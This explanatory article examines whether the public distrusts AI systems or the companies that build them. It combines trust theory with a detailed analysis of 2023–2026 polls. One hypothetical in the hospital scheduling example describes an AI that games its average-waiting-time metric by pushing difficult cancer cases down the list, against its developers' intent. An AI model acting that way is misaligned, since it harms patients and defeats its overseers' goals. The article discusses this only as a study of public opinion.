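# Do people fear AI or the people who build it? Public distrust and the influence of fiction

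## What is the difference between distrusting AI and distrusting its developers?

People can distrust artificial intelligence (AI) systems, their developers, or both. *Distrust of systems* is the expectation that an AI, such as a robot or chatbot, will be unreliable or act harmfully, whoever built it. *Distrust of developers* is the expectation that the companies, executives and researchers who build AI will be careless, incompetent or self-serving.

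People can distrust AI's developers without distrusting AI itself, or the reverse. A nurse may think that an AI company cares only about its share price and still use its chatbot every day, much as people who dislike oil companies still fill up their cars. An engineer may trust her colleagues' intentions but suspect that nobody knows how to control the AI they are building.

The two views also point to different remedies. Inspections, lawsuits or new owners might solve the problem if it lies with the developers. If it lies with the systems themselves, new owners would change little, and the options are to find better technical methods or not build the systems at all. Someone who says "I don't trust AI" could hold either view.

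### Trust, distrust, fear and blame

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They developed the model to describe one person trusting another at work, so applying it to a corporation or a computer program extends it beyond its original scope.

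On this definition, trust is an attitude to risk, and behaviour is a poor guide to it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because their manager would punish any foul play. A person can also be predictable without being trusted. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, his staff keep it to themselves because they know how he will react. The number of people who use chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how many trust them, since some users have no real alternative and others risk nothing by using them.

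Distrust is different from a lack of trust. A person who has never thought about a product neither trusts nor distrusts it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, treats distrust as a distinct attitude with its own grounds and lists seven of them, including incompetence, deception and malevolence. A person can also trust and distrust the same system, for example by trusting a chatbot with a recipe and distrusting it with a diagnosis. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which introduces a new questionnaire, sorts users into six profiles that differ partly in how trust and distrust coexist. A survey in which 40% of people say they trust AI therefore doesn't show that 60% distrust it.

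Fear is the dread of a harm that someone thinks might happen, and it depends heavily on the stakes. Nervous passengers fear flying even with a pilot they trust, while hardly anyone fears a weather app, however little they believe it. Blame is the judgement that someone is answerable for a harm that has already happened. A parent can blame a babysitter she trusted completely until the harm happened, and she can distrust another who has never done anything wrong.

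Fear of AI, distrust of its developers and views on who should be responsible for accidents are different attitudes, so a poll on one is a poor substitute for a poll on the others. "How worried are you about AI?" measures fear but doesn't specify what is feared; the respondent may be thinking of a company, a machine, a hacker or her job. "Do you trust AI companies?" measures opinions of developers, and a person who answers no may not be afraid of anything. When a pollster asks who should be responsible for an accident, some respondents may name whoever can pay for the damage, even if they expected someone else to cause it.

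### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues traced trustworthiness to three characteristics. Ability, which other writers call competence, is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that openly and consistently pursues profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle.

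A person can have some of ability, benevolence and integrity without having all three, as Mayer and colleagues show with the example of a workplace mentor. A mentor who means well but does not understand the company may tell the wrong people the wrong things and badly damage a young employee's career. An able and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee may use a mistake the employee confesses in whatever way most helps the company. So "they don't know what they're doing" and "they don't care what happens to us" are separate complaints about AI developers, and proof of technical skill answers only the first.

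Competence applies easily to machines as well as people, since a scheduling program can be good or bad at scheduling. Philosophers disagree about whether benevolence and integrity apply to machines at all.

### Four routes to harm

Developers might intend the harm an AI system causes, or knowingly accept it to get something else they want. For example, a firm might design a companion chatbot to keep lonely people paying, and the chatbot might work exactly as planned. Such cases give people a reason to distrust the developers, but no reason to think the system is unreliable.

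The case at the opposite end is an AI that acts against the aims of careful developers. They mean well and test thoroughly, yet training has left the system with a tendency they did not want and did not detect. This case supports distrust of systems, because better people would have got the same result. A critic can object that truly careful people would not release something they could not control. That objection has force, but it changes the case to one in which the developers were careless.

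In cases of misuse, the harm comes from people who use the system as a tool. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) separates harms in which AI amplifies human motives, such as the propaganda that European far-right parties made with generative AI, from harms in which the AI itself produces the error, such as court filings with invented citations. Misuse is mainly a reason to distrust the misusers. It counts against developers only if they left out safeguards they could have added, and against systems only if no safeguard would work.

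Carelessness and incompetence are reasons to distrust both AI and its developers. Negligent developers deserve less trust, as Victor Frankenstein does when he abandons his creature in Mary Shelley's novel. But the harm also comes from a machine that does not work as it should, and anyone who expects sloppy work from the whole industry has good reason to expect unreliable systems.

An outsider usually cannot tell whether more care would have removed a fault or whether nobody knows how to remove it. Carson and colleagues write that developers can reduce errors such as invented citations but cannot eliminate them, because the systems generate text by a process that involves chance. A lawyer whose chatbot makes up a case could fairly blame the company for some of this and the limits of current technology for the rest. Carson and colleagues' scheme does not separate the two, since it attributes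 the error to the AI either way.

### Two tests

Two thought experiments help show whether a given fear comes from distrust of AI or of its developers. Each involves imagining one change and considering whether the fear would remain. In the *trusted-builder test*, the most trusted people imaginable build the same kind of system, with the same powers, using the best methods now known. The test doesn't use an exact copy, which would contain the original's faults, or an ideal version, which would contain none. In the *obedient-system test*, the developers stay the same, but the system always does what they tell it to do.

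Neither test is enough alone. Someone who fears the company and separately fears the machine will stay afraid in both tests, and so will someone whose real worry is criminals. Making both changes at once tells them apart, because only the person worried about criminals will still be afraid.

| What the fear rests on | Trusted builders | Obedient system | Both changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | goes | stays | goes |
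| The system | stays | goes | goes |
| Each of them, separately | stays | stays | goes |
| Only the two in combination | goes | goes | goes |
| Something else, such as misuse or lost jobs | stays | stays | stays |

Suppose a hospital buys an AI to assign operating slots. Over the next year, patients with early cancers wait longer than before, and some die who would otherwise have lived. Ana, who is waiting for an operation, is afraid of the system.

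She first imagines that the finest surgeons and engineers she can think of had built the program. If her fear goes away, it depended on the vendor. She can then learn more by changing one ground of trust at a time. If she would still be afraid when the builders were morally faultless but no better at engineering than the vendor's staff, her worry is about competence. If she would be afraid whoever had built the program, perhaps because she thinks no one can foresee what it will learn from hospital records, she distrusts the system.

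Now she keeps the real vendor and imagines that the system obeys it perfectly. The result depends on what she thinks went wrong.

- She may suspect that the vendor told the system to favour lucrative operations. Obedience is then no comfort, and her fear is of the developers.
- She may suspect that the system found a way to improve its average waiting time by pushing difficult cases down the list, which the vendor never wanted and had taken pains to prevent. Obedience would cure that, while better builders might not have.
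- She may think that the vendor forgot to tell the system that tumours grow. It would obey the bad instructions and patients would still die, so this carelessness points to the developers alone.
- She may think that the instructions were sound and that the vendor never checked whether the system followed them. Trusted builders would have checked, and an obedient system would not have needed checking. Her fear goes under either change, because it took a negligent vendor and a wayward system together to do the harm.
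- Or a clerk has been altering urgency codes to move friends up the list. Better builders might have made the codes harder to alter, but she would still have to fear the clerk.

Carelessness appears twice in that list with different results, so the word "careless" alone does not settle whether a person distrusts the AI or its developers. The tests are also limited by what people can imagine, and many will assume that wonderful builders would naturally produce an obedient machine. Someone who fears the system but reasons this way will report that her fear disappears under the trusted-builder test.

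### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that "distrust of systems" is a confused phrase because machines can't be trusted or distrusted in the way people can. Ryan (2020) makes this argument in *In AI We Trust*, where he distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the other party will do what it is relied on to do. The affective account adds that the trusted party acts out of goodwill, because someone is counting on it. On the normative account, the trusted party also *ought* to do what it is relied on to do, and can fairly be blamed if it fails.

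AI meets the conditions of the rational account of trust, since people can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but they do not trust him. People feel betrayed when trust fails, but only disappointed when something they rely on fails, such as a lift. An AI has no goodwill and cannot be held responsible for its acts, so Ryan thinks people can only rely on it, though they can still trust the people and companies behind it.

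His target was the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines listed the technology itself as something to be trusted, along with its designers and the wider systems around it. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of that group, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

In *AI & Global Governance*, Bryson (2018) bases a similar view on accountability. She sees trust as a relationship between peers, and software is not a peer. She argues that nobody should *need* to trust an AI, because engineers can build it so that records show who did what and why. After every fatal driverless car crash, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. She fears that companies will escape liability by pointing to their products' autonomy.

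Critics have several replies. Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, holds that people can give a machine "quasi-trust" if it seems to them to be a social being, whatever its real capacities. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. Buechner and Tavani argue that people trust whole networks of humans and machines. Ryan answers that a user of eBay trusts the company and relies on the website. Another objection is that ruling out trust in machines also rules out distrust. People could still avoid a product, but they would have no word for the wary, constant checking that an opaque product from a powerful company may call for. A narrower dispute concerns systems whose workings nobody can explain. Fan thinks their opacity rules out justified trust, while *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron's claim that a sound record of past performance can justify it.

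The critics have the better case when it comes to studying public opinion. Ryan and Bryson argue about which attitudes are appropriate and where responsibility should lie, and neither claims that the public feels no trust towards machines. Even the definition by Mayer and colleagues requires only that the truster *perceive* the other party as acting with a will of its own, and people may well perceive a talkative chatbot that way. Ryan also confines his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, so it does not cover the more general systems that people picture escaping human control. Finally, people can expect harm from something that cannot betray them, such as a rotten bridge, and that expectation is the only kind of distrust that matters to someone about to cross it.

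The dispute affects how to read a survey item such as "I trust chatbots". A respondent who agrees may mean that chatbots usually work, that they are on her side, or that the companies behind them would not sell anything dangerous. Disagreement is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers have not settled on a questionnaire that would remove this ambiguity. McGrath et al. (2025) cite a review that counted 30 separate scales for trust in technology. Some scales deliberately cover both the technology and its developers. Körber's 19-item questionnaire, as listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes both "The system works reliably" and "The developers are trustworthy". A researcher who adds all the answers into one score cannot tell from it whether people distrust the system or its developers.

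Any comparison of public trust in AI tools and AI companies needs separate survey items for each. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 in which respondents rated their trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI and, separately, their trust in the companies. Other items covered whether the creators of AI put safety over profits and whether they can control all versions of it. The item on profits is about benevolence, but the item on control is harder to classify, because respondents who doubt that the creators can control every version may think the creators lack skill or may think that no one could do it.

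## Do people trust AI companies less than AI systems?

In a 2025 survey of people in about 70 countries, fewer people trusted AI companies (about 34%) than AI chatbots (55%). The figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarizes seven rounds of an online survey series called Global Dialogues. Americans on balance distrust AI companies, but most also say they have little trust in AI. It is harder to tell which they trust less, because few pollsters ask about both in terms similar enough to compare.

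### The Global Dialogues comparison

The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that collects public views on AI and takes them to developers and governments. Its call for partners, *Global Dialogues*, invited AI companies, among others, to add their own questions to the survey. The nonprofit therefore has ties to the industry, though its finding is unflattering to the companies.

In a fuller breakdown from Zarinah Agnew, the group's research director, 56.6% of respondents trusted chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. Net trust, the share who trust something minus the share who distrust it, was therefore about +41 points for chatbots and −2 for companies. About 28% took neither side on each question, so the gap doesn't come from people having no opinion about the companies. The group's headline, that people trust the AI "but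 not the companies building it", overstates the distrust, since nearly as many respondents trusted the companies as distrusted them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports this gap in three separate rounds of about 1,000 people each. Some of the 21-point gap may come from the wording of the questions. One asked how far people trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and the other how far they trust AI companies to do what is right. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the chatbot question is mostly about benevolence and the company question mostly about integrity. A respondent may find that a chatbot serves her well and still object to how its maker treats artists or competitors.

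The project used matched wording to ask about chatbots and about faith or community leaders. It found that 56.6% of respondents trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, compared with 44.2% for the leaders. The comparison between chatbots and AI companies did not use matched wording.

The project's figures need careful reading. According to another of its headlines, 58% of people trust AI chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) reports instead that 58% trust their chatbots and 30% trust their representatives. These claims differ because a person can trust both but trust their representatives more.

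### Did too many heavy AI users take part?

Participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. According to Banks, Prolific divided the world into regions and set each region's share of the sample to match its share of the world's population, which was 8.5% for Southeast Asia, for example. Where it had many members, it also balanced participants by sex and country. In regions where participants were harder to reach, it accepted people from any country in the region, first come, first served. Participants spent about 30 minutes in an online session in one of seven languages.

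The project calls the result "a representative sample of the globe", but an audit from inside the organisation is less favourable. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) scores each round from 0 to 1 by comparing each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the differences. If half the world were urban and half rural, for example, a sample that was 80% urban would score 0.7, because 30% of the sample would have to switch from urban to rural to match the population.

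Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for representativeness on gender and about 0.83 on continent. On country, gender and age combined, it scored only 0.34, where the maximum with 1,000 people is about 0.79. A low combined score is not unusual. The World Values Survey, a much larger academic survey, scored even lower because it covered fewer countries. Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but this reduces precision. The World Values Survey is large enough to offset much of that loss. After weighting, a typical Global Dialogues round is as precise as a random sample of 189 people. For comparisons by country and urban or rural residence, the figure falls to about 96 because the survey reached too few rural people.

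A random sample of 189 has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 21-point gap. Bias is a bigger worry. Hadfield's index covers only demographics, and he notes that results can still mislead if respondents are unusual for their group. A 60-year-old woman in rural Kenya who does paid online studies may use AI far more than her neighbours, and weighting by age, sex or country would not correct for that.

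Heavy users seem to be over-represented. Banks reports that about half of the participants in the first three rounds of Global Dialogues used AI daily by choice. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 34% of people across the countries it surveyed used AI at least weekly. In the United States, NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026) put daily personal use at 21% in November 2025. Neither survey covers the same countries as Global Dialogues, and AI use is higher in some large emerging economies, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

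The effect on the gap is harder to judge, because heavy users also think better of AI companies. A British poll from autumn 2026, reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, found that 34% of daily AI users had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 76% of people who never used AI. A sample with too many heavy users would therefore inflate measured trust in both the companies and the chatbots. Trust in both is probably lower than Global Dialogues suggests, but the gap could be larger or smaller.

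### Polls on companies and their leaders

American polls on AI companies differ in whom they survey and what they ask respondents to judge. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results of a survey of 1,048 American adults by the polling company Morning Consult on 6 May 2026. Respondents judged whether 16 people and institutions could be trusted to *use* AI responsibly, and the results were +16 for oneself and −14 for AI companies. Both figures are ratings of users, so they don't show whether people trust AI systems more than the companies that make them.

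AI companies' net score of −14 was worse than that of banks (−7) but better than those of large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Only respondents themselves, their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. AI companies' net score was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

Morning Consult also asks whether people trust individual brands to do the right thing. Across nine leading AI brands in March and April 2026, an average of 25% of American adults expressed trust, 17% expressed distrust and 58% had no opinion. Average net trust in the brands was therefore slightly positive, while AI companies as a group scored −14 that spring. However, the questions differed, and some of the brands are products, such as Google's Gemini, that carry the name of a familiar company. A majority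 had no opinion of each of five of the nine brands, including 73% who had none of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

Some of the highest levels of distrust come from a CNBC/Generation Lab poll of August 2026, which asked whether people trusted nine industry leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data company with military and police contracts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was at 75%. However, all 1,088 respondents were Americans aged 18 to 34, an age group whose views of AI have soured quickly.

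The poll also seems to have offered no "don't know" option, since the trust figures that TechSpot gives, such as 19% for Karp and 24% for Amodei, and the matching distrust figures add up to roughly 100%. If three quarters of American adults have no opinion of Anthropic, it's unlikely that nearly every young American has a considered opinion of its chief executive. Many respondents were probably judging technology bosses in general. When Morning Consult let people pick from a list of statements about American AI companies, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them, 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and most chose neither statement.

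Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters that the polling firm co/efficient carried out by text message and landline on 2–4 May 2026. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they have a problem with it. Voters viewed all eight executives in the survey negatively on balance, with net scores that included −3 for Nadella, −33 for Amodei, −51 for OpenAI's Sam Altman and −66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Nadella also ranked highest in the CNBC poll, but with a far worse score, which suggests that the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

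Among the companies themselves, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net rating of +20, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI had ratings between −20 and −42. OpenAI's rating is at least 29 points below the +9 it received in Morning Consult's tracking that spring. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because registered voters differ from adults in general and having a good opinion of a company is different from trusting it to do the right thing. Even so, the results are too far apart for a single number to represent American trust in OpenAI.

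In the autumn 2026 poll, 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 64% for social media companies, 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for Big Tech. Pollsters also ask about company leaders without naming any, as YouGov did when it asked Americans about "major AI companies" in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). This avoids asking people about executives they have never heard of, but respondents may answer with only the most famous one in mind.

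### Polls on the technology

The best-known American figures on AI itself measure concern, not trust, and a person can have both. A translator, for example, may be concerned about AI because they trust it to translate well. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited.

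Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Just over half thought it did equal amounts of harm and good. The survey also found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That figure covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it, and not AI companies specifically.

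In polls that do ask about trust in AI, Americans report little of it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans did not trust AI much or at all, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. In another YouGov survey two months earlier, 41% distrusted AI and only 5% trusted it "a lot". Opinion is unlikely to have moved 17 points in two months, so the difference probably comes from the questions. Morning Consult's figures from May 2026 are close to those from February: 15% trusted AI a lot, 22% some, 27% a little and 36% not at all. Laughlin describes this as nearly two thirds of Americans distrusting AI, which counts those who trust it "a little" as distrusting it, though nearly two thirds also trust it at least a little.

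Trust in AI output varies by task and country. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries asked about relying on AI output at work and giving AI tools the information they need. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 53% of employees trusted AI for work, but the share was between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe. In Britain, TechRadar reports, 32% of adults told the Office for National Statistics that they would not trust AI with any of the tasks it listed. In the United States, Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that trust in AI remained low, even though 51% of adults had used it to research topics that interested them.

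People may interpret even the word "AI" narrowly. When Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025, most took AI to mean chatbots and often left out other technologies that use it. If Americans do the same, the roughly 35% who trust "AI" are largely rating chatbots, the kind of system that 55% trusted in Global Dialogues. Differences between countries probably explain much of that gap. In Morning Consult's tracking, net trust in ChatGPT was +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India but only +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada.

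### Which figures can be compared?

News reports often combine polls that measure different things. The headline of Lahiri's Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust* calls AI's makers "even less trusted", and the article cites Pew's 52% alongside CNBC's distrust figures of 65% to 81%. The Pew figure measures concern among all adults, while the CNBC figures measure distrust among people under 35, an age limit the article doesn't mention. These figures can't show that people trust the makers less than the technology.

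Comparing answers within a single survey is a better test, and the American evidence there is mixed. In Morning Consult's May survey, 37% of respondents trusted AI a lot or some, and 63% trusted it a little or not at all. Counting "a little" as distrust, as Laughlin does, gives AI a net score of −26, worse than the −14 for AI companies. But one score can't be subtracted from the other, because the AI question offered four levels of trust in AI in general, while the company question was about whether companies would use AI responsibly.

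Morning Consult's brand tracking is a fairer comparison because it uses the same question for a product and its maker. In the United States, ChatGPT had a net trust score of +18 and its maker, OpenAI, had +9, a gap in the same direction as the one in Global Dialogues. However, 44% of Americans had no opinion of OpenAI, while 32% trusted it and 23% distrusted it. If the people with no opinion split between trust and distrust in the same proportion as everyone else, OpenAI's score would rise to about +16. So ChatGPT may score higher mostly because more people know it.

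The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's figures, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. The gap is only seven points, and the two figures concern different tasks. People might trust an AI company to be fair and still doubt that a chatbot will protect their personal data.

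| Poll | Sample | On the technology | On companies or leaders | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, 2025 (Collective Intelligence Project) | About 1,000 people online per round, about 70 countries | 55% trust chatbots to act in their best interests | About 34% trust AI companies to do what is right | Partly; the wording differs |
| Brand tracking, spring 2026 (Laughlin) | US adults | ChatGPT: +18 net trust | OpenAI: +9 net trust | Yes, but many people have no opinion of OpenAI |
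| Morning Consult, May 2026 (Laughlin) | 1,048 US adults | 37% trust AI a lot or some | AI companies: −14 net trust to use AI responsibly | No; different questions and answer scales |
| Ipsos, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 23,216 adults, 30 countries | 55% trust AI not to discriminate | 48% trust companies that use AI to protect their data | No; different tasks |
| Bentley-Gallup, 2026 (Gallup) | US adults | 39% say AI does more harm than good | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly | No; harm against trust, and any business counts |
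| co/efficient, May 2026 (Veleonis) | 1,566 US registered voters | 68% more concerned than excited | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and X/xAI: −20 to −42 net | No; concern against general opinion |
| CNBC/Generation Lab, August 2026 (TechRadar) | 1,088 Americans aged 18–34 | 45% expect AI to harm their careers | 65–81% distrust each of nine leaders | No; job fears against trust |
| YouGov, autumn 2026 (TechRadar) | British adults | – | 59% unfavourable to AI companies | No; companies only |
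| Pew, June 2026 (Pew Research Center) | US adults | 52% more concerned than excited | – | No; technology only |
| Economist/YouGov, February 2026 (YouGov) | US adults | 58% have little or no trust in AI | – | No; technology only |

### Do people judge chatbots by use and companies by reputation?

If the gap in Global Dialogues is real, one explanation is that people know chatbots first-hand but know companies only by reputation. Someone who fixes a dripping tap by following ChatGPT's instructions learns something about ChatGPT but much less about OpenAI, whose lawsuits and boardroom disputes she reads about in the news. Most Americans now have this kind of experience with AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

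In the British poll, people who used AI more often were less likely to have an unfavourable view of AI companies. The share was 76% among people who had never used AI, 55% among occasional users, 52% among weekly users and 34% among daily users. This suggests that the explanation is wrong in its simplest form, which predicts that using AI would raise people's trust in chatbots but make little difference to their opinion of the companies. Good experiences with a product may improve people's opinion of its maker, or people who dislike AI companies may avoid their products. Among former users, 69% had an unfavourable view, which fits either account because they may have left because they disliked the companies or come to dislike them because the products were bad. Only a study that followed the same people over time could determine which came first.

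US trends give more support to the idea that reputation matters. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% of adults in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands also rose at first, to about 12 points in October 2025, but fell to 8.5 by April 2026 while use kept rising. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health incidents involving chatbots and the spread of deepfakes. The timing alone is weak evidence that this news lowered trust, and people who start using chatbots later may be more sceptical to begin with. But if trust depended only on experience with chatbots, it should have kept rising.

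Politics also seems to shape these reputations in the United States. In March and April 2026, average net trust in the AI brands was about 19 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats. John Gerzema, head of the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that every AI firm in its reputation survey except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Chatbots give voters of either party much the same help, so the difference more likely comes from what people hear about the firms and their owners. In Britain, party affected opinions of AI companies much less than AI use did.

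Use and reputation are also less separate than the explanation assumes. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) cites TechCrunch editor Russell Brandom's argument that people's experience of social media is a big reason they resist the same companies' plans for AI. On this view, someone who distrusts Meta's AI may be judging the company by their 15 years on Facebook. Morning Consult's data partly fit his argument, since Meta AI was the only AI brand that a majority of people who don't use AI had an opinion on.

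Control may explain the gap better than use does. People choose when to open a chatbot and can ignore what it tells them, but the company can change its prices, its privacy policy or the chatbot itself without asking them. The Rutgers researchers found that Americans were far less comfortable with AI when it made decisions about them than when they used it as a tool. If control matters most, people should report less trust in systems that someone else operates, such as one that rejects job applicants. The 55% in Global Dialogues would then measure trust in chatbots that people control, and would be weak evidence of trust in AI systems more broadly.

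Researchers could test at least part of this with the Global Dialogues dataset, which the Collective Intelligence Project has made public. If people judge chatbots by use and companies by reputation, the gap in trust between the two should be wider among daily users than among people who rarely use AI.

### Do people distrust all large companies?

Another explanation is that AI companies score badly because people distrust powerful institutions in general. Amodei, one of the executives in the polls, takes this view. In a social media post that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thinks the causes go back decades and that AI is only the latest case. As the chief executive of an AI company, he has an obvious reason to prefer this account, since it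 puts much of the blame on events before his company existed, but it may still be right.

Several results support him. In Global Dialogues, respondents trusted chatbots more than corporations, civil servants and faith leaders, and trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. We would expect this if people distrusted most institutions, including AI companies. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, respondents trusted themselves and the people close to them most. Every institution had a negative score, and AI companies were near the middle of the list. The British poll also shows that much of the hostility to AI companies is ordinary hostility to large industries, as half of the respondents disliked Big Tech and nearly half disliked fast-food companies.

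However, the public doesn't dislike all large companies equally. American voters in the co/efficient survey liked Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which are among the largest companies in the world and also build AI. But liking these companies didn't mean trusting them with AI. When voters chose which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, Google came first with only 10%, and 59% chose none or were unsure. A person can trust Google to find her a plumber without knowing whether it will be careful with AI, which fits Mayer and colleagues' point that ability is specific to a domain.

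AI also does badly compared with other industries. Of the 198 categories of American brands that Morning Consult tracks, AI was the tenth most distrusted, at 25.5% of people who knew the brands. Tobacco was the most distrusted at 32.2%, and social media was almost level with AI at 25.4%. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling "far more unpopular" than AI companies, but AI companies were nine points more unpopular than Big Tech. General distrust of business would not explain these differences between industries.

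Amodei's explanation also doesn't account for the high score of chatbots in Global Dialogues. It can explain why AI companies scored low, but those same companies make the chatbots, and a person who distrusts every large company has good reason to distrust their products too. General distrust of companies can produce the gap only if many people judge the product separately from its maker.

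## Does distrust of the companies carry over to the systems?

Americans who distrust AI companies tend to distrust AI systems too, but a person's opinion of the companies only roughly predicts what they expect of AI. The most detailed evidence is from Bullock and colleagues, who analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They compared each respondent's answers about the companies and the systems, so they could check whether the same people distrust both. A gap between two averages, such as the one in Global Dialogues, can't show this.

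### What the survey asked

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have called for an AI rights movement, surveyed 1,099 American adults online between May and July 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The sample closely matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

| Measure | What respondents rated | Possible answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
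| Trust in industry | Companies, as one of the "parts" of AI systems | 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) | 3.42 |
| Trust in industry | Whether creators of large language models put safety over profits | No (1), not sure (4), yes (7) | 3.19 |
| Trust in industry | Whether creators of an AI can control all versions of it, now and in future | No (1), not sure (4), yes (7) | About 3.41 (corrected) |
| Trust in AI technologies | "I trust game-playing AI" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | 4.15 |
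| Trust in AI technologies | "I trust large language models" | As above | 3.99 |
| Trust in AI technologies | "I trust chatbots" | As above | 3.75 |
| Trust in AI technologies | "I trust robots" | As above | 3.74 |

The average was 3.34 for industry and 3.91 for AI technologies. This difference is in the same direction as the Global Dialogues gap, but the questions and answer scales differ. Respondents with no view of chatbots might choose the middle of the agreement scale, while those with no view of companies have to put a slider somewhere between "not at all" and "very much".

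The survey also allowed a fairer comparison, because it used the same slider for companies, engineers, governments, training data, the algorithm and its output. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports some trust in the engineers, training data, algorithm and output. That list omits companies, as well as governments, in which trust was low. Engineers are developers too, so some people may distrust the business without distrusting its technical staff.

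The mean for creators' control in the table above has been corrected. Bullock and colleagues' article gives it as 4.84, the same mean it gives for a question about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. If the industry average of 3.34 and the means for the other two items are right, the mean for control must be about 3.41. Published percentages also rule out 4.84. According to the Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023), only 27% of respondents trusted creators to keep control. Even if everyone else had answered "not sure", the mean would have been about 4.81.

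IT Brief New Zealand printed the full split as 27% yes, 27% not sure and 26% no, which adds up to only 80%. If the last figure is a misprint for 46%, the mean would be 3.43, very close to the corrected value. The 4.84 is most likely the government figure copied into the wrong row. Recalculating the mean from the public raw data in Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* would settle the matter. The error shouldn't affect the article's main results, which use the three-item average. But a reader who believed the 4.84 would think Americans were fairly confident in developers' control of AI, when only about a quarter were.

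### How much do the two kinds of trust overlap?

Trust in industry and trust in AI technologies had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 45% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Knowing how much someone trusts AI companies helps a good deal in predicting how much they trust AI, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

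Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, because a small set of survey questions measures an attitude imprecisely. This error makes correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, which were 0.76 and 0.90. The corrected correlation is about 0.81, which means the two attitudes share about two thirds of their variation.

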